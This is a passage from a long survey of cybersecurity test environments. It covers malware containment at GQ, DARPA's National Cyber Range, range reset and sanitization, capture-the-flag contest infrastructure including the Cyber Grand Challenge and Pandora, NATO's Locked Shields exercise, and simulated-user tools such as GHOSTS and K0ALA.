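| Drop | The gateway blocks it |
| Redirect | It goes to a different destination |
| Reflect | It goes to a stand-in server inside the farm |
| Rewrite | The containment server alters what passes in either direction |

Rewriting gave the researchers the finest control. In one illustration, a bot asks an outside server for a file called bot.exe, and the containment server changes the request to cleanup.exe. When the outside server sends that file, the containment server replaces it with an error message, so bot.exe appears not to exist. The containment server could also impersonate a destination that had never existed. As a further safeguard, a filter at the gateway capped the rate of connections, both overall and to any one destination.

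The researchers worked out the rules for each sample by trial. They first blocked everything, sending each attempted connection to a "sink", a server that accepted any traffic without replying meaningfully. They then studied what the malware was trying to do, picked out the connections that seemed to fetch orders, and allowed only those, as narrowly as possible. For example, they might permit only web requests whose addresses followed a particular pattern, since permitting all web traffic would also let through attacks on websites. They ran the sample again and refined the rules. In an example report for a spam-sending bot called Grum, GQ forwarded 682 connections to the bot's controllers and reflected 144,997 attempts to send mail.

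Blocking by default also caught unexpected attacks. In 2008, GQ hosted machines from the Storm botnet that relayed messages between other bots and their controllers. The sink began to receive attempted file transfers because someone upstream was using these relays to log in to websites with stolen passwords and plant malicious code in their pages. Articles at the time often stated that the relays did no harm themselves, and looser rules based on those accounts would have let the attacks through.

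Even one permitted message could cause trouble. Waledac bots stopped working when they connected to GQ's imitation mail server, because it didn't give the greeting that Google's servers give. The researchers therefore let each bot send a single harmless test message to Gmail. An organisation that lists spam sources soon listed GQ's addresses, because the bots had identified themselves to Google's server with a distinctive word, "wergvan", and Google reported machines that used it. Kreibich and colleagues then stopped allowing the test messages and had the imitation server fetch the greeting from the real one and pass it on to the bot.

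Another stand-in failed because it followed the official mail standard too strictly. Some bots repeated greetings or left out punctuation, so the exchange never reached the point where the bot would send its spam. The connection counts looked normal, and the researchers noticed the problem only when they saw how little mail they had collected.

There were good reasons to doubt that the middle course could last. Kreibich and colleagues mention that Botlab, another project that ran spam bots, stopped taking new samples because its researchers had concluded that even a harmless-looking message might set off an attack elsewhere. Criminals could also mix test addresses into their mailing lists and abandon any bot whose mail failed to arrive there. Kreibich and colleagues reply that such a trick could stop the malware from working but wouldn't make the farm unsafe, as long as the researchers could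 still tell commands from attacks. They accept that the method would fail if the two became indistinguishable.

The work was also slow and manual, and GQ had no automatic way to confirm that a set of rules did what its author intended. Experiments were hard to repeat, too. Graziano, Leita and Balzarotti note in *Towards Network Containment in Malware Analysis Systems* that malware's behavior depends on the state of outside servers, which the researcher doesn't control. A sample that attacks on Monday may do nothing on Friday because its controller has gone offline. This matters more for comparing two attackers under the same conditions than for watching a particular botnet.

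### The National Cyber Range

The US military needed much larger networks than DETER could provide, and some of its tests involved secret weapons and systems. Seven teams planned a National Cyber Range for DARPA. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), announcing that it would lead one of them, described realistic tests of this kind as infrequent, expensive and time-consuming. The USC Information Sciences Institute's *ISI to Help Build DARPA National Cyber Range* (2009) reports that the DETER group joined a rival team under an $8.6 million award to the contractor SPARTA.

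*Test & Evaluation Lessons Learned at the National Cyber Range* (Tamburello, 2016) lists the four "hard problems" that DARPA set: running tests at several security levels at once, imitating complex networks quickly, automating the work, and sanitizing the equipment afterwards. These problems are closely connected. For example, if staff can't thoroughly sanitize a computer that has held top-secret data, it can never be used in an unclassified test, and the range must buy separate equipment for every security level.

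#### Keeping simultaneous tests apart

The builders used "encapsulation" to mean enclosing each test in its own sealed set of machines and connections. *A Secure Architecture for the Range-Level Command and Control System* (Rosenstein and Corvese, 2012) explains how the control system of APL's version did this. The range that entered service, at a Lockheed Martin site in Orlando, Florida, may work differently in detail.

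APL assumed that attackers had already taken over every machine in a test. It therefore didn't rely on VLANs, which separate tests only through the settings of a shared switch. It used a switch that connects and disconnects the physical circuits, so two tests had no shared path for data. Each test had its own controller inside its enclosure, and the control system destroyed both when the test ended. Requests from a test to the range's central controls passed through a guard that accepted only a few kinds of request.

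The central controls were also split among three components, so none could start, plan and execute a change alone. The first received requests, such as adding a machine to a test. The second checked each request and drew up a list of steps from a fixed template that included the security checks. The third checked the list again and carried it out, and only this component could change connections or power.

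Rosenstein and Corvese acknowledge that this did not remove the risk from insiders. Staff with enough access could still have leaked data between tests and then altered the logs to hide it.

#### Building, running and cleaning

*The National Cyber Range* (Christensen, 2015), a briefing by the range's director, describes a six-step cycle. Staff and the customer define the test, and software then picks machines from a common pool, connects them and configures the programs on them. The team runs the test and collects the data, and a sanitization tool cleans the machines and returns them to the pool. The first half of this cycle is recognisably Emulab's method. However, Emulab's standard images gave a researcher a plain operating system, while the range could supply copies of military networks, along with web and email servers that imitated the public internet.

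Christensen reported that automation had cut timelines from weeks or months to hours or days, and that staff could reuse machines even after exposure to sophisticated malicious code that nobody had analysed. DETER's planners had said that such code needed a sealed room. Christensen was an operator presenting to potential customers, and the briefing doesn't include timings for particular tests or any measure of how well the machines were cleaned.

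The range ran seven large-scale experiments for several Defense Department organisations during a one-year trial phase, as DARPA's *National cyber range rapidly emulates complex networks* (2012) reports. In October 2012, DARPA transferred the range to the Test Resource Management Center, the Pentagon office responsible for test facilities.

By 2016, the range could run four tests at once at different levels of secrecy and imitate networks of up to 40,000 nodes, according to the Test Resource Management Center's *National Cyber Range*. That was over a hundred times the number of PCs in DETER, though most of the range's nodes were virtual machines. Customers used it to test products and weapon systems, analyse malware and rehearse missions. Tamburello adds that the range had supported major training exercises with thousands of remote users. These figures cover its first four years under the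 Pentagon, and it may well have grown since.

### Reset, sanitization and residue

Resetting a range returns it to its exact starting state so that the next run is a fair repeat of the last, while sanitizing it means verifiably removing data and malicious code so that someone else can safely use the hardware. Restoring a snapshot can reset a range very well without proving that the underlying computer is clean. Wiping the disk may clean it, but someone must then reinstall the network before another test can run.

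An incomplete reset can distort results by changing the network, making it easier or harder for the next attacker to break in. At Tarnbeck, the fictional haulage company, one attacker might leave a remote-control program on the backup server, which the next could use to get in. Or the first might change an administrator's password, so that the one in the old spreadsheet no longer worked.

Ranges use five main methods, often in combination:

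| Method | What it restores or checks | What can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot revert | A virtual machine's saved disk, and its memory if saved | Changes outside that virtual machine |
| Golden image | The files on a physical or virtual disk | Old data in unused disk space; altered firmware |
| Scripted rebuild | Machines and settings listed in a description | Anything the script doesn't replace |
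| Disk wipe | Nothing; it leaves the disk blank | Altered firmware; copies on other devices |
| Firmware check | The low-level software in hardware components | Anything on the disk; components outside the check |

**Snapshot revert** is usually the fastest, because the hypervisor only has to discard the changes since the snapshot. GQ could do this automatically, for example by returning a machine to a clean state and infecting it again if its bot sent no mail for 30 minutes. The method relies on the malware staying inside the virtual machine, which Kreibich and colleagues state as an assumption. Malware that broke out into the physical host would survive every revert, and so would any files it had copied to a shared server outside the snapshot. Staff also need to revert all the machines together. If they restored Tarnbeck's domain controller but not its workstations, the passwords stored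 on each might no longer match, and an attacker would meet faults unrelated to the company's security.

**A golden image** is a master copy of a correctly prepared disk, which staff write onto each machine. It suits physical computers, and GQ kept some because certain malware won't run if it detects a virtual machine. Restoring a computer over the network took about 6 minutes. Restoring it from a hidden part of its own disk took about 10 minutes, but all the machines could do this at once. Malware with full control of the machine might also alter the hidden copy.

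Emulab's image loader was faster, at 88 seconds for one PC and 117 seconds for 80 together, partly because it skipped the empty parts of the disk. For one standard image, it wrote 550 megabytes to a 3-gigabyte partition. The new operating system would treat the rest as free space, but the last user's data could remain there until something overwrote it. That data wouldn't run by itself, but a user with administrator rights could read it. This is a serious problem if the data was secret, unless the same team uses the machine next.

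White and colleagues considered and rejected an apparently more efficient approach, which compares the files on a disk with a master copy and replaces only those that have changed. One reason was security, since a program can falsify a file's date and so hide a change from any comparison that relies on dates. The approach was also slower on their disks. When one project ran several experiments in a row, however, Emulab could give it back the same PCs without reloading them. They acknowledged that an earlier experiment might have changed something on the disk, but considered this rare.

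**A scripted rebuild** creates the network again from its description. If the script starts with blank virtual machines, little of the previous run can survive inside them. If it only repairs existing machines, it has the same weakness as LARIAT's clean-up scripts. A rebuild can also introduce new differences. A script that installs the newest version of a program may produce a network in March without the vulnerability that attackers used in January. To keep the rebuilt range the same as the original, the designers need to specify the exact version of every program and keep copies of the packages.

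A disk wipe overwrites the disk, usually with zeros, to remove old data that may remain after a new image is loaded. DETER's plan for malware called for wiping every machine in the experiment, including the firewall. Staff would then scan the machines and return them to the pool only if they were clean. They would not wipe the drive that held the malware samples and saved results, because its contents were needed for later runs. Instead, they would mark it as possibly infected and keep it powered off except inside a closed experiment. Solid-state drives need a special erase command because they hold spare blocks that ordinary writing doesn't reach.

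**A firmware check** covers software below the operating system. When a computer starts, firmware in a chip runs first and loads everything else, so malware there could infect a newly installed disk. DETER's planners placed malware that alters firmware in one of their higher risk classes, to be accepted only case by case and with extra restrictions. Staff check firmware by comparing it with a known good copy, and rewrite it if the two differ. A check that runs on the suspect computer may get false results, and a check of the main chip would miss the separate firmware in network cards and disk drives. APL's design also called for extensive tests of new hardware and firmware before use, in case they arrived from the supplier faulty or compromised. In their public descriptions of the National Cyber Range, Christensen and the Test Resource Management Center promise a known clean state but don't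 explain how the sanitization tool handles firmware.

### What thorough resets cost

Suppose Tarnbeck's white team wants to run the same attack 100 times to find out how often it succeeds. Reverting all 20 virtual machines takes 2 minutes, so 100 resets take 3.3 hours. Wiping the physical disks, reinstalling everything and checking the firmware takes 40 minutes, so 100 resets take 67 hours. If each attack lasts an hour, resets take up about 3% of the total time when the team reverts the virtual machines and 40% when it wipes the disks.

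The team could cut the 67 hours to less than 7 by building ten copies of Tarnbeck and running them side by side. That takes ten times the hardware, and the copies have to be identical, or the team will be averaging results across ten slightly different companies.

A faster plan is to revert snapshots after most runs and do a thorough reset after every tenth. The 90 quick resets take 180 minutes and the 10 thorough ones take 400, for a total of 9.7 hours. This works well as long as nothing gets out of the virtual machines. If the team checks after run 30 and finds altered firmware on a physical host, it has to treat all ten runs since the check after run 20 as suspect.

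## Capture-the-flag contests and their infrastructure, 1996 to 2020

Testbed operators could question a researcher before an experiment and refuse a risky one, but the organisers of a capture-the-flag contest invite skilled attackers, sometimes offer them prize money, and must keep everything working for a few hours or days. The best-known contest began in 1996 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. According to CTF Wiki, it had no clear rules or purpose-built platform in its early years, and teams brought their own targets. Organisers have since written software that automatically determines which teams have broken into which targets, and they have had to protect it from the players.

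### Two formats

In the challenge-board format, also called Jeopardy-style after the American quiz show, players choose puzzles from a board. Each puzzle is independent of the others and may be a file to analyse or a small server with a flaw that leads to the flag. Teams compete for points but never attack each other.

In the attack-and-defence format, every team gets an identical machine that runs several flawed programs, called services. Each team looks for flaws in its own copy, repairs them without breaking the services, and exploits the same flaws on other teams' machines to steal their flags.

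Vigna, Borgolte and colleagues (2014), in *Ten Years of iCTF*, describe an attack-and-defence contest that the University of California, Santa Barbara, had run since 2003 and that grew from 7 teams to 123. They found that only 8 of the top 50 contests on the listing site CTFtime used this format, because it is much harder to run. The organisers must connect teams that are trying to break into each other's machines. One flaw in the scoring system can stop the whole event, and the organisers can't simply run it again because the players have already seen the services.

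A challenge board is easier to contain because players don't need network access to each other. But if everyone shares one copy of a vulnerable server, the first player to take it over can delete the flag. Some platforms therefore start a separate container for each team and destroy it after a time limit. A team that breaks its copy can start a new one.

Google's open-source contest platform, kCTF, runs each challenge in its own sandbox, a restricted environment for untrusted programs. Google's *kCTF VRP Setup* asks for reports of two failures, in which a player could break out of the sandbox and solve a challenge in an unintended way, or could read the flags of other challenges. Google set up two challenges with secret flags and invited researchers to steal them. A flaw in the Linux kernel can defeat the isolation of every container on a machine. Google stopped accepting such flaws in 2023,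 after 42 kernel exploit submissions.

### One scoring round

Attack-and-defence contests run in short rounds, often called ticks. Vigna and colleagues use the example of a small social network, in which each user has a name, a password and a private status message. The flag is one user's status. A round then goes as follows:

1. The organisers' checker, a program called the scorebot, creates a user with a new name and password and stores a new flag as the status. Because flags change, the organisers can tell a fresh break-in from an old one.
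2. The checker logs in with the password and reads the flag back. It also tries the service's other functions. If it can't connect, it marks the service as "down", and if it gets a wrong answer, it marks the service as "non-functional".
3. The other teams attack. An attacker knows the user's name but not the password, so reading the status requires a flaw in the service.
4. The attackers submit the stolen flag to the scoring server before it expires.
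5. The server adds up the thefts and failed checks and changes the scores.

The second step stops a team from protecting a service by switching it off. Legitimate Business Syndicate, which ran DEF CON's contest from 2013 to 2017, set out the scoring in *Finals 2013 Rules* (2013). A team lost 19 points if other teams stole its flag for a service, and those teams split the points, so three teams got 6 each. A team also lost 19 points if its service failed the check, and those points went to the teams that had kept that service running. A team that switched off a service therefore lost as many points as one whose flag was stolen.

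A team that recognised the checker could still cheat by answering it and refusing everyone else. Attacks in the 1999 DARPA data had accidentally stood out from ordinary traffic, and here the players would be looking for such clues. The iCTF organisers made the checker's connections appear to come from constantly changing teams and added random delays so that its timing would not identify it.

The organisers also stored decoy flags through the same functions as the real one. Otherwise, a team could have searched its outgoing traffic for the live flag and blocked any message that contained it, without repairing anything. These disguises complicated the checker. It would mark a healthy service as broken if it tried to read a flag before it had finished storing it, so the organisers had to enforce the order of those two steps.

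### Restricting the players

At DEF CON in 2013, each team had its own block of network addresses and a single cable to the game network. The conference network also gave the teams internet access. Players could log in to their team's vulnerable machine, but only inside a "jail" that denied them full control. Under the rules, the jail was part of the organisers' infrastructure, which nobody was allowed to attack. The organisers promised to congratulate any team that broke out and then take the access away. Penalties ranged from a warning to cutting the team's network cable.

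Later organisers relied more on technical limits. Legitimate Business Syndicate's *Finals* (2017) describes teams that put a wrapper around a service to stop it from reading the flag. The organisers called such tricks "superman" defences, because they protected a team even if it didn't understand the flaw. The organisers could design services to resist these tricks, but they found it much easier to run the machines themselves and give teams little or no access. They also limited each team's traffic to about the speed at which they could record it, which made the network harder to flood.

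In 2018, a new group, Order of the Overflow, took over. Its *A New Order for a New Era* sets out the rules. The organisers ran every service machine and tested each patch before installing it. For most services, they also limited how many bytes a patch could change. They dropped the uptime penalty, since a patch that failed the tests never reached the machine. A team that attacked the infrastructure or overloaded a service faced removal without warning and possibly a ban of more than a year.

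Enforcing the rules could itself distort the results. In 2020, the organisers disconnected the team Tea Deliverers for about six minutes, roughly one round, because they thought its patch broke a rule against disguised code. According to Order of the Overflow's *DC 28 CTF Postmortem*, the patch was only compressed, and the organisers should have asked the team first.

### Failures and repairs

The 2008 iCTF resembled a cyber range more than a normal contest. *Organizing Large Scale Hacking Competitions* (Childers, Boe and colleagues, 2010) describes how 39 teams each attacked their own copy of a four-machine network belonging to a fictional terrorist group, Softerror.com. Players broke into a web server, then a financial or development server, and finally a machine that held a virtual bomb. The copies and a test network needed 160 virtual machines.

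One kind of firewall was part of the puzzle, and players had to switch it off to reach the bomb. A second kind kept each team inside its own copy of the network. It ran on the physical host, which players couldn't reach from their virtual machines, so even a team that had taken over its whole network could not interfere with another team.

Even with this separation, a few teams lost their connection when they damaged their web server, which all traffic had to pass through. The organisers tried to help, but a mistyped command could have taken the entire contest offline.

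The organisers also hadn't checked whether Softerror.com existed. It did, and a team wrote to ask whether it was supposed to attack the real site. The contest ran on a closed private network with addresses that internet routers don't forward, so containment didn't depend on the teams reading the scenario correctly, and nobody attacked an outside target.

Scoring went worse because the automatic tools were untested and soon failed, so about ten organisers had to judge exploits sent in by email. Teams that waited too long for an answer emailed again, which lengthened the queue. One team disarmed its bomb minutes before the end, which settled first place, but Childers and colleagues had little confidence in the rest of the ranking.

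In 2009, 56 teams competed to infect the browsers of 1,024 simulated users and empty their bank accounts. The system was very slow at first because most components were not written to handle many requests at once. One team then discovered that the simulated bank accepted transfers of negative amounts, which would have let it drain the other teams' accounts. The team reported the flaw to the organisers instead of using it.

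The scoring database had errors that year too, but the organisers had logged every transaction and could restore the correct scores. Vigna and colleagues recommend an append-only table in which each row records the change in score, the reason and the component responsible. If someone finds a bug, the organisers can correct the formula and recalculate the scores. DEF CON's organisers did this in 2018, after miscounting defence points for two days.

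The iCTF organisers also repaired the links between components. One year, every component read the central database directly, so changes to its layout broke other people's code. The organisers put a fixed interface in front of the database. They also tried having the database send out updates, but it needed restarting whenever a delivery failed. In later contests, each component fetched updates itself.

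Organisers can't correct scores by recalculating them if a fault kept teams from stealing valid flags. In 2018, a DEF CON team exploited a service for about 45 minutes and received only flags full of zeroes. The organisers fixed the fault but could not award the missing flags. The next year they added a program to detect outdated flags, but in 2020 they wrongly believed it was monitoring every service. A faulty configuration change sent new flags to the wrong copies of one service, and teams with a working attack again scored nothing. If a test of an AI agent had the same fault, it would record a successful attack as a failure.

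### The Cyber Grand Challenge

In 2016, DARPA held a contest in which each team's computer system had to find flaws, patch its own services and attack the others without human help. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge* reports that the contest began with over 100 teams and ended with seven in a final in Las Vegas. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the final, records 96 rounds in just over nine hours. Communications of the ACM put the contest's budget at $55 million.

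#### A reduced operating system

The services ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA adapted from Linux. DECREE had only seven system calls, the requests a program can make to the operating system, while a modern system has hundreds (Thompson and Vidas, *CGC Monitor*). A DECREE program could send, receive or wait for data, claim or release memory, obtain random numbers, and stop. It could not open a file or start another program. DECREE programs also had their own file format, so ordinary Linux could not run them.

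*House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018) explains that the organisers accepted two kinds of proof because there were no files to hold a conventional flag. A system could crash a service with agreed values in the processor's instruction pointer and one other register, which stood for running the attacker's own code. Or it could extract four consecutive bytes from a secret page of memory, which stood for stealing data.

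The seven systems had no direct connection to one another. They submitted patches, traffic filters and attacks to a central system, which ran them and returned the results. No network cable led off the stage, and a robot carried data out on discs. The organisers also limited each system to 10 attacks per round on each of a rival's services, to prevent flooding.

The organizers prohibited attacks on the infrastructure and also checked for them. Thompson and Vidas (2018) call the contest "the classic situation of running untrusted software." The organizers simulated the contest's machines on 32 servers, ran the teams' submissions there and watched for tampering with the operating system. They found no attempts, so the final did not test how well this monitoring would have caught one.

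#### Scoring and repeatability

A service's score for each round was the product of three numbers, with a maximum of 4. Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if a patch broke functions or slowed the service. Security was 2, or 1 if any rival attacked the service successfully. The third number rose from 1 to 2 with the share of rivals that the system had attacked.

Installing a patch took a service offline for a round, which reduced its score for that round to 0. Suppose a rival attacks a service every round and the system attacks nobody. Unpatched, the service earns 1 point a round. With a perfect patch, it earns 0 in the first round and 2 in each later one, so patching breaks even after two rounds and is ahead after three. If nobody ever attacks the service, the same patch loses 2 points. Price and colleagues found that several teams lost points by patching services that no rival had broken.

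The organisers wanted the same inputs to produce the same scores every time. They generated all random numbers from a known starting value, which they mixed from contributions by DARPA and every team so that nobody could predict it. Timing was harder to control, because small differences in how the operating system scheduled programs could change a short service's measured speed. They got repeatable timings only after moving the infrastructure to the FreeBSD operating system and tuning it.

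This control also let Thompson and Vidas replay each successful attack and step backwards to the flaw. Developers had planted 109 flaws in the 82 sets of services. The competing systems broke 20 of the sets, half of them in ways the developers had not intended. Six attacks used bugs that the developers didn't know about, and four used a planted flaw in an unexpected way. A grader that recognised only the planned solutions would have missed these ten.

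#### What the machines achieved

Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won, and the company received $2 million. Zurier (2016), in *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*, reported that Mayhem had crashed more than halfway through. According to fuzyll's analysis of the data in *the only winning move*, it did nothing for roughly the last 30 rounds. It could still win partly because a working service that nobody had broken earned half the maximum score without any action, and most services were never broken.

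DARPA (2016) announced that Mayhem would then play in DEF CON's own contest, which also used the DECREE environment that year. Mayhem finished last of 15 teams, with 72,047 points against the winner's 113,555. Legitimate Business Syndicate's *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016) notes that it pulled ahead of human teams many times during the game. Because the humans worked on the same simplified system, this comparison is fairer than one between scores from different contests. But it covers only one event, and Mayhem's technical trouble in the earlier final is a reason not to treat its score in either contest as a precise measure of skill.

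#### The price of simplicity

DECREE's services were so small that one extra page of memory could reduce a patch's availability score to zero. The organisers had padded each program with a PDF and unnecessary calculation to soften this effect. Teams could remove the padding and use the freed memory and computation for general defences, which protected a program without correcting its flaw. The organisers had designed the performance penalty partly to discourage such defences.

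Competitors could still recognise the contest environment even though it was simple. One team added a decoy flaw to most of its patched services. The flaw was easy to exploit in common analysis software but impossible to reach on the contest's machines, because an instruction that reports details of the processor behaved differently there. Several rivals tried to exploit the decoy and failed.

Another team ended some successful attacks with an endless loop, which used up the victim's processor time and could slow its other services. The limit on the number of attacks did not prevent this. Price and colleagues did not establish whether the loops changed any scores.

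DECREE's largest omission was everything around the vulnerable program, such as employees' accounts, shared folders and stored passwords. Mayhem could find and exploit a flaw in an unfamiliar service, but the contest did not test whether it could use a dispatcher's workstation to reach Tarnbeck's customer database. Testing that would have required many more system calls for the organisers to control and monitor.

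### Pandora and the dangerous tool

DECREE's incompatibility with ordinary computers later became a containment measure. In *Pandora*, Jiang, Choi and Ko (2020) designed a range for automated attack tools that might behave unpredictably during development. They assumed that such a tool could escape a virtual machine and damage the physical host, which was reasonable because researchers had already found flaws in virtual-machine software that allowed this. The 1988 Morris worm, which Jiang and colleagues describe as an attempt to measure the internet, had also shown how much damage a program could do without its author intending it.

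Pandora runs the vulnerable target on DECREE, inside a virtual machine. The attack tool runs on ordinary Linux and sends its exploits to a manager program on DECREE, which tries them on the target. If malicious code compiled for DECREE escapes, other computers should not be able to run it.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on a laptop. They combined a fuzzer, which feeds a program many inputs until it crashes, with a tool that turns crashes into exploits. Together, the tools broke a simple service written for DEF CON's 2016 contest, and their exploit took control of the same register as one supplied by the service's author. The researchers then compiled a program for DECREE that prints ever larger numbers, as a harmless stand-in for malware. It ran on DECREE, but the file would not open on two ordinary Linux systems.

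The second test confirmed that the file formats were incompatible, but it did not test whether the attack tool could escape. The tool ran on ordinary Linux, so DECREE's file format did not confine it. A tool that could write a new Linux program, or attack another machine over the network, would not need to move a DECREE file at all. Jiang and colleagues' threat model included a tool that used a network connection to reach systems beyond the range, but they left network protection out of the scope of their design.

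## Live-fire exercises, simulated users and the replica internet, 2010 to 2026

Unlike the Cyber Grand Challenge, which tested programs on their own, a live-fire exercise includes the organisation that would normally surround them. A blue team defends a working network while a red team attacks it in real time, and the defenders also have to write reports, brief their superiors and keep services running for other people. The builders therefore need to simulate the network's users and the internet beyond its firewall.

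### Locked Shields

The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn, Estonia, has organised the annual Locked Shields exercise since 2010. NATO CCDCOE's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026) reports more than 4,000 defenders from 41 nations in the latest edition. They formed 16 blue teams averaging about 250 people, and most took part from their own countries.

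The 16 teams work through separate copies of the same crisis at the same time. Each plays a rapid reaction team sent to help Berylia, a fictional ally under attack. The teams defend power grids, 5G networks, and satellite and battle management systems. In 2026 the organisers added an election system and planned about 8,000 attacks over two days. If that figure covers all the teams together, each faced about 500.

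According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Locked Shields 2026* (2026), the teams had a training and familiarisation period from 13 to 21 April, before the exercise on 22 and 23 April. Real administrators know their own networks, so without this period the exercise would mostly have tested how quickly the teams could learn an unfamiliar network.

Besides technical defence, teams in Locked Shields investigate evidence, answer questions of international law, handle public communication and advise on national decisions. NATO CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025) mentions a redesigned scoring system that rewards collaboration and resilience. Before the 2026 exercise, 16 teams from partner institutions played a warm-up called the Partners' Run. In USTP's *Warm up for NATO CCDCOE cyber defence exercise* (2026), the exercise's director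 explains that the organisers wanted a strong performance in every field. A team that stopped every attack but handled the legal questions badly could therefore lose to a team with weaker technical defence. This is sensible for training a national response, but it makes a team's overall rank a poor measure of its technical defence.

The 2025 edition also introduced cloud-based infrastructure. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, reports that it hosted more than half of the virtual machines in 2026, though it gives no total. It set up more than 50 accounts for the teams, each with several applications to defend. The red team hid its command servers behind more than 100 deployments of CloudFront, an AWS service that ordinary websites use to deliver their pages. This made the exercise more realistic, because real attackers also hide behind popular services. But CloudFront is a live commercial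 service, so the organisers could not contain this part of the exercise just by keeping it disconnected from the internet. They presumably had to rely on separate accounts, correct addresses and the red team staying within its scope.

### What players found unconvincing

Players in early US Air Force exercises quickly noticed when a replica was unrealistic. *Synthetic Cyber Environments for Training and Exercising Cyberspace Operations* (Harwell and Gore, 2012) traces the service's simulators back to a 2002 exercise called Black Demon. The organisers borrowed parts wherever they could find them, and the four sites ended up with slightly different networks. The networks carried little traffic to hide the attackers, and resetting them took hours.

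The Air Force then spent five years trying two commercial traffic generators designed to test the speed of equipment. Their packets did not follow internet standards closely enough for firewalls and intrusion detectors to inspect them properly, so the defenders did not see the alerts that real traffic would have caused. Harwell and Gore worked for a company that sold cyber simulators, so they had an interest in finding rival products inadequate, but the fault they describe is specific and plausible.

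Students learned to tell when an attack was coming by watching the instructor, who had to sit at a keyboard to launch each one. The developers then made attacks start automatically on a schedule. They also used virtual machines to cut the time for restoring the core services to under ten minutes. They kept some physical security devices because the Air Force wanted its staff to train on the products they used at work, and the makers of those devices offered no virtual version.

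Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), which had run more than 125 exercises for the US military since 2011, heard similar complaints. *R-EACTR* (Dobson, Podnar and colleagues, 2017) reports that participants most often request more realism. After one exercise, participants objected that the tools differed from those they used on real operations. A member of another team thought the team's dealings with outside organisations had been unrealistic.

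The SEI responded by designing the people and surroundings as well as the network. For a 2016 exercise called Cyber Forge 11, a 21-member team worked in a familiar conference room on its own base, in uniform and with normal meals. The network had hundreds of user accounts, and staff answered chat messages as the organisation's network provider, intelligence unit and commander. The commander demanded briefings at short notice to put the team under pressure. On the fourth day, the white team sent attacks and intelligence reports in quick succession.

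Dobson and colleagues acknowledge that every addition costs money, and they look for the point at which an exercise is realistic enough for its purpose. An unfamiliar room may matter a good deal to a human team learning to work together, but it would make no difference to an automated attacker. Empty mailboxes or implausible files would affect the attacker much more.

### Simulated users who operate real programs

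Staff can play a commander over chat, but not every employee at every workstation for two weeks, so the SEI's free GHOSTS software simulates those users. *GHOSTS in the Machine* (Updyke, Dobson and colleagues, 2018) describes two layers. A client program on the workstation can operate a browser or a word processor, and a character supplies the reasons for doing so. The character has a job, a list of tasks and, in some cases, hostile intentions. Friendly and hostile characters run the same client, so players can't identify the enemy by looking for a particular program.

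The character's tasks form a timeline, which the client carries out. Actions can be specific, random or repeated, and a character can also do nothing until a set time or until something happens on the network. A timeline for a dispatcher at Tarnbeck, the fictional haulage company, might look like this:

| Time | Action | Traces left behind |
|---|---|---|
| 08:05 | Opens the mail program and answers a colleague | A sent message, a log entry at the mail gateway, a copy in the colleague's mailbox |
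| 08:20 | Checks ferry times in a browser | Browsing history, saved images, a name lookup on the network |
| 09:00 | Changes two rows of a delivery spreadsheet on the file server | A new modification date, an entry in the list of recent files, a login record on the server |
| 09:25 | Stops for a random period of up to 40 minutes | A gap in all of the above |

Simulated users run real programs mainly because of the traces those programs leave. If a script requested a ferry timetable without opening a browser, the request might look much the same on the network, but an attacker who later took over the workstation would find no browsing history. Updyke and colleagues rejected such shortcuts because they thought players would detect them. Real programs also have vulnerabilities, so a simulated user who opens an infected attachment can give the red team a foothold.

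GHOSTS also limits what each character knows. A central server tracks what a character has learned and could plausibly know, so that a clerk does not react to news before it reaches the office. Staff can send new instructions to a single workstation during an exercise, for example to run a malicious script so that it looks to the players as if the employee ran it.

In a Cyber Forge exercise, the clients for 100 simulated users exchanged 3.7 million messages with the central server over 34,579 user-hours, or nearly two a minute per user. They recorded about 1.65 million user actions in the same period, roughly 48 an hour for each user. If players could see the messages, they could easily recognise the simulated users, and they might mistake the steady contact for malware checking in with its controller. Updyke and colleagues therefore say that this traffic must be hidden from players, which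 is the purpose of a separate control network.

#### Working from the screen

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which had built LARIAT for the earlier detector tests, also developed its simulated users to operate installed programs. *Advanced Tools for Cyber Ranges* (Braje, 2016) describes software that controls these programs through their programming interfaces. Some programs have no suitable interface, so the laboratory built a second tool, K0ALA, which works from the image on the screen. To visit a website, K0ALA finds the address bar in the image, moves the mouse there, clicks and types the address.

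K0ALA can do this through the connections for a keyboard, monitor and mouse, so the controlling software runs on another machine. An intruder who lists the programs on the workstation will not find a simulator, as they might with a client such as GHOSTS. However, the method depends on recognising the right image, and an unexpected window could cover the button it needs. Braje lists the ability to respond to such windows as future work.

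Lincoln Laboratory's simulated users can also recover from some failures. If the company's mail server goes down, a user can send the message through webmail. The developers combine small actions into longer tasks, so an analyst can search for facts on a topic and put them into a document. They had begun to model several users working together, for example on parts of a military order that a commander would assemble.

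#### Victims, cost and variation

A range that tests phishing, in which attackers trick people with false messages, needs employees who sometimes fall for it. *Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments* (2026) uses GHOSTS to create five roles for a replica industrial network. Two are victims, one in the office and one in the plant, who can unknowingly click a malicious link or start malware. *ACTING* (2026) describes a platform for linking separate ranges. Its simulated users have different levels of computer skill and respond to deception accordingly, and trainers can change their behaviour during an exercise.

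Scripting the simulated users lets staff choose how likely an attack is to succeed. If Tarnbeck's simulated dispatcher opens every attachment, the red team will always get in. Such an exercise shows what attackers do after phishing works, but its success rate doesn't measure how often phishing would work on real people.

Simulating users with full desktop programs takes a lot of computing resources because every simulated user needs a working operating system. CMU SEI's *GHOSTS NPC Framework* describes three clients with different trade-offs. The Windows client operates Office, browsers and remote desktops, and the SEI recommends it when players will watch the desktop. A newer client runs on Windows, Linux and macOS. The third generates network traffic without opening real programs, so one machine can host hundreds of simulated users. That traffic may be enough for defenders who watch the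 network from outside, but an attacker who breaks into a machine running the third client will find little evidence of work.

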